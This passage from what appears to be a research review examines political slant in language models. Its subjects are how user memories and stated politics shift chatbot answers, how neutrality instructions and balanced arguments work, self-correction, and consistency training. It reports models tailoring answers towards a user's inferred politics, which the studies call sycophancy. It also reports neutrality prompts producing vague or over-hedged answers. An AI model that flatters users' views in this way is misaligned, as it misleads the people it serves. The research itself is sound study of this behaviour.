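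This suggests that the imagined auditor accounts for a modest part of the lean in most models and perhaps a larger part in GPT-5. But the retiree and the ordinary American were both filling in surveys, so the models may still have responded as if a researcher would read the results. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one. Their main experiment strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a score from a bare prompt does not predict the answers a user with known politics will receive.

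### Context that users do not type

Few people state their party before asking a chatbot about taxes, but the chatbot may already have that information from custom instructions, earlier conversations or saved memories. Users often do not choose what goes into these memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in the memories of ChatGPT users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to save, change or delete something. Most studies of slant use bare model calls, which leave out all this context. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues showing that the same prompt can get different answers from a bare call and from a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session.

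In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested both custom instructions and memory in ChatGPT. They created one persona with typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one with typical Democratic views, and one with no stated views. They never told ChatGPT which party a persona supported. They then asked eight questions on other subjects.

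The answers differed along party lines. Answers to the Republican persona used the words "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. The answers given with no persona shared the most vocabulary with those given to the Democratic persona through custom instructions, which is consistent with a left-leaning default. But the test used only eight questions, and shared vocabulary is a crude measure of political similarity, since two essays can use the same words to reach opposite conclusions.

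ChatGPT saved no memories when the researchers repeated the four statements ten times, so they had to discuss each subject with it instead. It saved a view on abortion after eight messages, and then a view on diversity programmes immediately. It saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights. Two users with the same politics could therefore have very different profiles.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoided this problem by writing the memories himself. He gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, each with a fixed set of ten search results. A hidden message before the question contained a one-line memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", which does not resemble a role instruction. He then scored the first three sources each answer cited, from −1 (all from left-leaning publishers) to +1 (all from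 right-leaning publishers).

The Republican memory moved the score 0.125 to the right, which is equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The Democratic memory moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the presence of a memory alone does not explain the rightward shift.

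Hagar suggests that the leftward shift was smaller because the citations already leaned left. This ceiling explanation is much less convincing here than for Törnberg and Schimmel's item shares, because the models' average scores without a memory were between −0.10 and −0.36, well short of −1, and every set of results contained three left-leaning articles to cite. The idea that the models already assume a left-of-centre user works better here, since the word "Democrat" would then add little. Another possibility is that "Republican" simply prompts the models to include right-leaning sources that they would otherwise leave out.

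Other memories had more worrying effects. One was that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. An answer can cite an article to criticize it, so these figures do not show how often Claude endorsed the claims.

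### Memory in real accounts

Real chat histories are messier than one-line memories and often contain nothing about politics. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from 38 US students. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, with and without the student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views.

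Adding the history did not significantly change the ratings overall. They rose only where the model could infer the student's politics, by roughly a quarter to half a point. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guess about their views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%. A history full of recipes and coding questions thus gives a model little basis for political sycophancy.

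For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT's memory feature in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. The project warns that its preliminary numbers may change. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The questions covered the candidates, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

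Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the two answers with memory score +1.0 and +0.5, and the two without it score 0 and −0.5. The four gaps between an answer with memory and one without are 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 1.0. The gap between the two answers within each setting is 0.5. Subtracting this run-to-run variation leaves 0.5 as the effect of memory.

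In the real data, the remaining effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measures how much memory changed the slant, but not in which direction. To find the direction, the researchers compared the answers with each participant's politics, which they had collected separately and never shared with ChatGPT. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the participant's side. This shift is small but statistically significant at the usual threshold.

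Only 2 of the 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for explicitly recommended a candidate, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and they attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a passage from the project, according to which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

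Several differences likely explain the contrast with Törnberg and Schimmel's shifts of 28 to 62 points. Their cue stated the user's politics outright, while many ChatGPT memories probably contain little about politics. Jain and colleagues found an effect only where a model could infer the user's views. A model that has to return one letter also has to change its whole answer to accommodate a user, while one that writes out its answer can shift the emphasis slightly. The forced-choice results show how far models can move, but they are a poor estimate of how far the answers ordinary users get shift.

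The effect may still be larger than the Princeton average for users whose politics are obvious from their history. The average also leaves out personalisation that does not depend on memory, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The project cites Chang and Chen (2026) for evidence that personalisation can change a chatbot's responses even when the responses never mention the personal information.

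According to the project's summary, personalised responses "contain more partisan slant", but a gap between two answers does not show which is more slanted. In one of its examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so moving towards the user's side brought it to the middle of the scale. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off and one that scored −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Two examples could easily reflect chance, but they show why the direction of a shift is not enough to tell whether an answer became more slanted. If ChatGPT's default answers lean towards Democrats, moving them equally far towards each user's side makes them more neutral for Republicans and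 less neutral for Democrats.

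## Instructing the model to be neutral

If one sentence about the asker can shift a model's answers to the left or right, a sentence asking for neutrality might counteract the shift. This is the easiest remedy for slant, since anyone can type the instruction and nobody has to retrain the model. But "neutral" can mean several things. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how prompt construction affects measured stance, labels answers "neutral" if they present both sides evenly, decline to commit or are ambivalent. A model told to be neutral could give any of these answers, and some are much more useful to the reader than others.

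### Readers as judges of slant

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University tested an instruction to be neutral in 2025. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They then had 10,007 Americans judge the answers, which produced 180,126 judgments, or 18 each.

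Respondents compared the answers in pairs. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then which way the bias went. The researchers averaged these judgments into a slant score for each model, where a negative score meant a lean towards Democrats.

Different sets of judgements can produce the same average slant score. In a simplified scheme, a judgement counts as −1 if the respondent thinks an answer favours Democrats, +1 if they think it favours Republicans and 0 if they see no slant. If 30 respondents in 100 see a Democratic slant, 13 see a Republican one and 57 see none, the score is (−30 + 13) / 100 = −0.17. This matches the published score for OpenAI's o3, but the score would be the same if 17 saw a Democratic slant and 83 saw none. A score can therefore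 move towards zero because fewer people see any slant or because more people see the opposite one.

Respondents saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. In answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored −0.02, they saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21. Gemini's score was therefore close to zero mainly because its answers on most topics seemed neutral, and only partly because opposite slants cancelled out.

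Westwood and colleagues then told models to take a neutral stance. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), this significantly reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. The announcement gives no figures for either change. With the instruction, the models used more ambivalent language, including "balance", "complex", "sides" and "careful consideration". Harrison reports that respondents also considered these answers higher in quality. Republicans became only modestly more interested in using the models again.

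Republicans had perceived more slant than Democrats to begin with, so their ratings had further to fall. The larger effect among Republicans therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction suited them better. Different starting points also complicated the comparisons of how far models move for conservative and liberal askers.

### How approval changed on each side

In a later experiment, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. The table shows each side's average approval of four kinds of answer from GPT 5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 20 issues. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to a participant's position on the issue in question, not their party.

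| GPT 5.4's answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced, by instruction | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Instructing the model to give a balanced answer cut the approval gap between liberals and conservatives from 0.12 to 0.01. Conservatives' approval rose by 0.08, while liberals' fell by 0.03. Each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued for its own views. If these ratings predict behaviour, a company could make its default answers balanced without losing many partisan users.

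Besides neutrality, the instruction called for a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Simply telling a model to "be neutral" doesn't define what counts as a side or how much space each one gets, so it might work less well. Stray and colleagues had only GPT 5.4 write balanced answers, so it is unclear whether other models would do as well.

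Their definition of neutrality requires more than equal approval from both sides. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the most equal approval. This procedure selected the balanced answer on 60% of the issues and no other type of answer on more than 15%. Grok's default answers show why the first step matters. The two sides approved of them almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on 95% of the issues another answer did better with at least one side and no worse with the other.

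### Perceived slant and actual content

Readers' ratings are the right measure if the aim is an assistant that both sides trust, but they are weaker evidence about what an answer contains. For example, some readers may find an answer that recommends abolishing the death penalty less slanted if the model adds that the issue is complex, even though the recommendation and the reasons for it have not changed. Westwood and colleagues found that ambivalent wording increased along with perceived neutrality, so some of the improvement could have come from tone alone. Researchers could measure how much by adding only the cautious phrases to the original answers and having people rate them again.

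Tone is probably only part of the explanation, because the answers can also differ in what they tell the reader. Harrison describes a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty, which gave strong arguments from both sides. An Alibaba model's answer, which respondents thought leaned left, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

People's ratings of bias may also partly reflect how much they like an answer. Stray and colleagues asked participants about approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarised the issue and whether it included their own view, and the ratings were strongly correlated. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a new round of the ratings from late summer 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they scored as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans seem to prefer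 neutral answers to ones that echo their politics. But the same pattern would appear if people called the answers they liked unbiased. The test of the neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers instead of comparing ones that already differed in many ways.

### Milder answers that point the same way

Debevc and colleagues measured content more directly. They had Gemma and Qwen models take the Political Compass Test in different roles, including a centrist one. They counted how often a model chose one of the two "strongly" options and how often its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction (0.50 is chance). The averages in the table leave out Gemma 3 1B, which answered at chance with or without a role.

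| Measure | Gemma 3 27B: no role → centrist | Average of seven models: no role → centrist |
|---|---|---|
| "Strongly" answers, economic | 0.61 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.40 |
| "Strongly" answers, social | 0.57 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| Left-wing answers, economic | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Libertarian answers, social | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.63 |

The centrist role made the answers much milder but hardly changed which side they took. Milder answers alone are enough to bring a compass score closer to the centre. For example, a model might give left-wing answers to 13 of the 18 economic statements and right-wing answers to the other five. The full width of the answer scale is worth 1.11 points on an average economic statement, so if the four options are evenly spaced, a strong answer counts for about 0.555 points and a mild one for about 0.185.

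| Answers | Left-wing | Right-wing | Economic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 8 strong, 5 mild | 3 strong, 2 mild | −3.33 |
| Centrist role | 3 strong, 10 mild | 1 strong, 4 mild | −2.22 |
| No strong answers at all | 13 mild | 5 mild | −1.48 |

With the centrist role, the invented model's score moves a third of the way to zero, even though no answer changes sides. If the model stopped giving strong answers, the score would move more than halfway to zero. A researcher who looked only at the coordinates would conclude that the instruction had removed much of the slant, although the model still agreed with the left as often as before.

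However, a user may reasonably prefer a mild opinion to a strong one. The test also has no middle option, so a model had to take a side on every statement. A good portrayal of a centrist would not necessarily score 0.50 either. If the typical centrist in a model's training text favours private freedoms and some regulation of business, an accurate portrayal could still give mostly left-libertarian answers.

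Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat their own default position as centrist, since the two sets of scores are close together. A simpler explanation is that models take "centrist" as an instruction to avoid the outer options, and get little guidance from it on which side to take. Asking each model to place its own default answers on the left-right scale would help to distinguish between these explanations.

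The same pattern can occur in free text. *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the *Washington Post* test with more natural prompts and dropped questions that did not reflect a real party divide. GPT-5.5 gave both left- and right-leaning arguments in 81.1% of its answers. Under stricter scoring that considered which arguments an answer preferred, 72.6% still showed at least some preference for the left. A model could therefore fully follow an instruction to cover both sides and still keep much of its lean.

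### Partisan structure behind balanced text

A model can also write balanced text while still representing partisan differences internally. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied this by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct version's neutrality came from Meta's further training, not from an instruction in the prompt.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as the model processes text. In earlier work, a simple classifier learned to separate Republican from Democratic tweets using the Instruct model's hidden states. That work used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and given one tweet from each party, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 93.5% of the time. The classifier's weights define a partisan direction, which gives any hidden state a score for how far it lies towards the Republican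 or Democratic end.

Tam gave the base and Instruct versions of the model 84 sentence openings and scored their hidden states. The base model often continued the openings in a partisan voice, from either side. It completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and it called access to abortion a right. The Instruct model described the policy in neutral terms and summarised arguments for and against abortion access. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.235 for the base model.

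Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These features were active on some of the 84 openings in the base model but on none in the Instruct model.

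In a final experiment, Tam strengthened individual features while the models were writing. With the progressive feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programmes a moral imperative, but the Instruct model still described them in balanced terms. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting what the model writes.

The evidence that partisan structure remains is strong, because the classifier found it in the Instruct model. But the claim that training cut the connection goes too far, because in earlier work Tam reversed some of the Instruct model's stances by pushing it along the whole partisan direction instead of along single features. So the connection still exists, though it is weaker than in the base model. Tam also acknowledges that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning, because the classifier was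 trained on the Instruct model. Tam studied one small model, tested the strengthened features on only 12 openings, and gave examples of the balanced text without ratings from other readers.

Tam suggests that earlier studies may have found a left lean only because forced choice prevented the models from giving balanced answers. This may be true of Llama 3.1 8B, but not of models in general. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, Llama Maverick, a newer model from the same company, answered freely, and liberals approved of its default answers more than conservatives did (0.70 against 0.59).

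A neutrality instruction leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it cannot remove partisan structure either. At most, it changes how the model uses that structure in one conversation, and other context may counteract it. Tam suspects that a model could become partisan again as it infers a user's politics. The study did not test this, but the experiments with asker cues make it plausible. An important test would be to combine a neutrality instruction with cues that the asker is partisan and measure how much of the usual shift remains.

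### Developers' standing instructions

Users rarely ask for neutrality, but developers can ask on their behalf. However, a developer's stated aim is poor evidence of how its models answer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Fox Business quotes its direction to "assume an objective point of view" on political questions. Yet respondents in Westwood and colleagues' first round gave OpenAI's models the strongest left-leaning ratings of any company. Elon Musk vowed to make xAI's model, Grok, politically neutral, but Hall reports that Grok received the most left-leaning ratings in the later round.

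Standing instructions can have a large effect when they are specific. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven leading models 70 political statements under 12 system prompts, each describing a political outlook at one of three strengths, and once with no outlook. The system prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in scores for tradition against progress, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose outlooks that were far apart. The small share for model choice is more informative, since a model that didn't follow the prompts would have increased it. None of the prompts asked for neutrality, though, and a model that readily adopts a revolutionary outlook may still fail to give neutral answers.

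Even instructions with no political content can change measured slant. The *Post*'s system prompt limited answers to 30 words of simple language and told models not to give "the essay" a title. In the LessWrong rerun, removing these instructions greatly changed how often the models gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system prompt, as published by the *Post* | 80% | 43% |
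| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The last row changes the questions as well as the prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of the instructions. But the first three rows show a drop of 46 points for GPT-5.5 without an instruction to be balanced. *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that the word "essay" may encourage a model to argue for one side, although the differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error. Language models scored the answers in the rerun, but one of these judges matched the newspaper's own labels in 178 of 180 cases.

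The rerun is also relevant to the test of the neutrality instruction, because Westwood and colleagues had used the same system prompt with a longer word limit. Part of the slant their instruction removed may have come from the rest of the prompt. To measure how much a neutrality instruction helps ordinary users, researchers would have to add it to a company's real system prompt and change nothing else.

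Developers' own evaluations don't isolate the effect of a neutrality instruction. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, according to eWeek. Such scores reflect everything that shapes a model's answers, including its training. A well-written neutrality instruction could add nothing because training had already made the model even-handed, or it could make up for poor training, and the score would look the same.

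In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested the combined effect of training and system prompts in six deployed systems, using 7,500 conversations in which the user's political identity varied at random. All six systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of them held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism. Timoneda concludes that restraint on political topics reflects a policy rather than an inability to adapt. The experiment cannot show whether that policy comes from training or from a system prompt.

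### Vaguer answers

More ambivalent language can make an answer less useful. Someone who asks whether to support a school voucher scheme learns little from being told that the issue is complex and needs careful consideration. In the feedback that Stray and colleagues collected, people praised balanced answers for clarity and conciseness less often than default answers. Those who disliked balanced answers were also more likely to complain about clarity and coherence.

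On average, few people seem to dislike balanced answers. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. But balance was unpopular on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 points lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people objecting to any mention of the other side's argument, an objection that no rewording of a balanced answer could satisfy.

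Hall warned in Harrison's article that neutral answers could also reinforce the status quo, since an answer that recommends nothing gives the reader no reason to want change. Hall compared this to the Fairness Doctrine, a US rule introduced in 1949 that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues instead. A model told to be neutral could likewise avoid them, which would reduce the count of slanted answers and so look like an improvement.

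### False balance

A neutrality instruction may also lead a model to treat a settled question as open. Hall gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide. Google soon fixed the answer. The example shows that a model can equivocate absurdly, but not whether a neutrality instruction caused it or how often it happens.

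Neither of the large studies of readers could measure this risk. Westwood and colleagues chose questions that depend mainly on values. Stray and colleagues excluded purely factual disputes, so they allowed questions about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. Some participants complained of false balance, but one of the published examples is about school vouchers. That participant wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin", which expresses a strong opinion about policy rather than identifying a factual error.

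Related experiments are fairly reassuring. In Timoneda's conversations, most systems kept to their position on climate change whatever the user's politics. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of the three models it tested resorted to false balance when a user expressed scepticism about science. Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was sceptical. However, these results can't rule out the problem, because a sceptical user is not asking for balance. An explicit instruction to treat both sides equally pushes a model much more strongly towards presenting a weak case as a serious one.

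### Refusing to argue a side

An instruction to stay balanced conflicts with a request for a one-sided speech or essay. Goldfarb and colleagues count refusing such a request as a failure of neutrality. By their standards, a standing instruction without an exception for these requests could make a model less neutral whenever it led the model to add an unwanted counterargument.

OpenAI's model may have done this in the Swedish election study, but it had no added neutrality instruction, so the result shows only that excessive balance can occur. A neutrality instruction could also add more caveats to one side's essays than to the other's. Amayuelas and colleagues score how much a model hedges when it argues for a policy and when it argues against it. Comparing the two scores with and without a neutrality instruction would show whether this happens.

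A better instruction would tell the model when to be balanced. It might ask for both sides on questions of value, accuracy on questions of fact, and a strong argument for one side when the user requests it. The model would still have to decide which kind of question it had received, and that decision can itself be political, as in the earlier example of whether the rich pay "their fair share."

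## Adding opposing arguments, asking for revision, and retraining the model

A neutrality instruction relies on the model to recall both sides of an issue and weigh them fairly. Developers and users can also put opposing arguments in the prompt or have the model check and rewrite its answer. If they have access to the model's weights, they can train it to treat the two sides alike.

### Supplying arguments and sources

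Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how models respond to arguments in the prompt. They took 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about 500 human-written arguments on each side. Some debates are political, such as gun control, while others are about questions like whether golf is a sport. The model chose between two positions 90 times for each version of the prompt. The baseline version had no arguments, and the others had arguments from one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers from both sides.

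The models' answers mostly matched the side argued in the prompt. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Its answers always favoured removal when the prompt contained only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when the prompt contained only arguments against.

Mixed arguments had less predictable effects. When the prompt contained only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B always opposed it. With one favourable argument among the opposing ones, the model opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. If its answers had reflected the balance of arguments in the prompt, it would still have opposed the law most of the time. The single favourable argument may have been enough for the model to return to its default position.

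These results do not show that balanced arguments reduce slant. Triedman and Shmatikov measured open-mindedness. Their score rises when a model's most common answer flips, and it gives the most weight to flips under balanced arguments. A model that went from firmly left to firmly right after reading equal numbers of arguments from each side would therefore score highly. Balanced arguments also made Claude Opus 4 less neutral by one standard. It declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of runs without arguments, but stopped declining when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones.

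A single argument can also shift a model's answers. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) gave four models the 62 Political Compass statements, each with an argument for or against it written by GPT-4. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), Command R's average went from −0.38 without an argument to +0.39 with supporting arguments and −1.04 with opposing ones. But DeepSeek-R1 hardly reacted to supporting arguments, and Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement even when the argument opposed the statement. Kaur interprets the shifts as sycophancy, but the prompt never attributed the argument to the user, so the models may have responded to the argument itself rather than deferred to the user.

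Very short arguments seem to have less effect. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* gave each side's case in only a few words, as in "Turkey cites treaties and Greece cites legality". The models kept the same stance under all five prompting techniques in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue.

A chatbot that searches the web receives whole articles, which can slant an answer through their choice of facts even if every fact is true. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same issue. An automated process split the content into single facts and marked those that might sway a reader. Llama 2 7B repeated 55% of the slanted facts from the left-leaning articles, 57% from the centrist ones and 60% from the right-leaning ones. Giving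 a model articles from every side can therefore balance the slanted facts that reach the reader, but it does not filter them out. If the articles all lean one way, the answer will probably lean that way too.

### Asking the model to check its answer

*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of self-checking. Three small models wrote 600 answers on six US policy topics, half of them partisan and half moderate. Each model then judged whether its own answers were partisan. GPT-4o mini identified all the partisan answers and correctly judged 87.7% of the moderate ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified only 44% of the partisan answers, and Llama 3.2 3B wrongly labeled more of the moderate ones as partisan.

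Liu and colleagues describe GPT's result as a 100% reduction in partisan responses, but they measured detection and did not score any rewritten answers. The task was also fairly easy. They produced the partisan answers by asking for the model's perspective and the moderate ones by telling it to consider Democratic and Republican viewpoints, so a model could often tell them apart by checking whether an answer mentioned both parties. When GPT checked the other two models' answers, it caught 99.5% of the partisan ones but recognised only 65.8% of the moderate ones. A filter with that error rate would send about a third of moderate answers back for unnecessary revision.

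Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, did score the corrected text. Five models with up to 14 billion parameters summarised transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional proceedings in about 100 words. The researchers deliberately induced liberal or conservative slant, then tried to remove it in three ways:

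- **A reasoning prompt** told the model to identify the policy, list the speakers' arguments for and against it, and plan a neutral opening before writing.
- **Repeated self-correction** had the model write a draft, audit it for loaded language and partisan framing, and rewrite it using the audit and the transcript.
- **Preference training** changed the model's weights, using pairs of better and worse summaries.

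An LLM judge, Qwen-3-32B, rated neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). The table shows the published scores averaged over the five models. The researchers tested self-correction separately, under stronger pressure to slant the summary.

| Condition | Neutrality score |
|---|---|
| No slant induced | 4.24 |
| Slant induced, no remedy | 1.72 |
| Slant induced, reasoning prompt | 4.16 |
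| Slant induced, preference training | 3.98 |
| Stronger pressure, draft → revision | 2.47 → 4.49 |
| Stronger pressure with reasoning prompt, draft → revision | 3.47 → 4.56 |

The reasoning prompt recovered about 97% of the lost neutrality, and preference training recovered about 90%. The headline claim is that self-correction raised scores from 2.14 to 4.56, but those scores come from two different tests, and the published scores for the first test average 1.72, not 2.14. The fair comparison is between draft and revision, which still shows a gain of one to two points.

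### Added slant and default slant

Undoing slant that a prompt has added is easier than removing a model's default slant. The models in this experiment could already write fairly neutral summaries, since they scored 4.24 when the prompt added no slant. The remedy only had to counter the prompt's effect, and the models could check their summaries against a fixed text, the transcript.

A model with a default slant has no such neutral version to return to. If it treats a left-leaning account of immigration as balanced, it may check its own answer, find no slant and change nothing. However, the revised summaries scored slightly higher than those written without pressure, which hints that revision could also help with ordinary text. To test this, researchers would have to apply the same revision to summaries written without pressure.

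### Training for consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) targets default behaviour. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, built a test from 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz. A model receives the same request about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that each is good. Combining the 50 pairs with four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong) and five request templates gives 1,000 pairs of requests.

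An LLM judge scores the answers on two metrics. For Sentiment Consistency, it checks both answers together for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and loaded words. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the ratings are averaged.

Despite its name, the second metric measures average helpfulness rather than consistency. If the three ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that helps the left fully and the right partially scores 75%, while one that helps both partially scores 50%. The metric is still useful alongside the first, because a model could be perfectly symmetric by giving everyone the same evasive answer.

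Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used about 1,000 prompts, half asking how good or bad something is and half beginning "Tell me about". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, and the reward depended on the kind of prompt:

reward = r_help(h), for "how good or bad" prompts

reward = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a), for "tell me about" prompts

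Here h is a helpfulness score, and r_help runs from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a fully helpful answer. The second formula multiplies a reward for balance by one for usefulness. To judge balance (b), Gemini compared each answer with two reference texts it had written on the topic, one subtly left-wing and one subtly right-wing, and gave the middle position the highest reward. The published values give these products:

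| Position between the two reference texts | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Mildly to one side | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| At one end | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A mildly slanted but helpful answer scores higher than a balanced but noncommittal one. This scoring discourages the vagueness that an instruction to be neutral can produce, but it tolerates some slant.

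After training, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 judged these results, while a different model was the judge during training, so the gains are not explained only by the model learning to score well with the training judge. With three other judges, the gain in Sentiment Consistency ranged from 25 to 39 points. Even by GPT-5.5's scores, the training removed only about half of the measured asymmetry.

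The helpfulness result covers only political requests, so it does not show how the training affected other tasks. The score also rewards compliance whatever the request. For example, one pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and a model gains points for arguing that either is good. As with other mirrored requests, the fairness of the score depends on how comparable the paired requests are.

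### Tests outside the training set

Three further tests checked whether the effect carried over. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. That test also uses paired requests, so the result mainly shows that the improvement holds for different wording and subjects.

The other two tests are less like the training. In one, Qwen had to trade off the lives of people from different groups. Its valuations of other political groups differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 on average before training and about 5 afterwards. The other test used Qwen's choices between policies to place it on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and the Republican Mitt Romney +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side. Another language model simulated the politicians' positions, so the exact distances are uncertain.

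The training still depends on its reference point, the midpoint between Gemini's left-wing and right-wing texts, which is neutral only if the two sides are equally slanted. The scale that Amayuelas and colleagues built from each model's own writing has the same limitation. Phan and colleagues audited the reference texts and found the left-wing and right-wing versions clearly distinguishable for nearly every topic, but this does not show that they are equally slanted. They acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any imbalance.

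### Prompting compared with training

Phan and colleagues ran their prompting baseline on Claude Opus 4.7, not on Qwen. They added to the prompt the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
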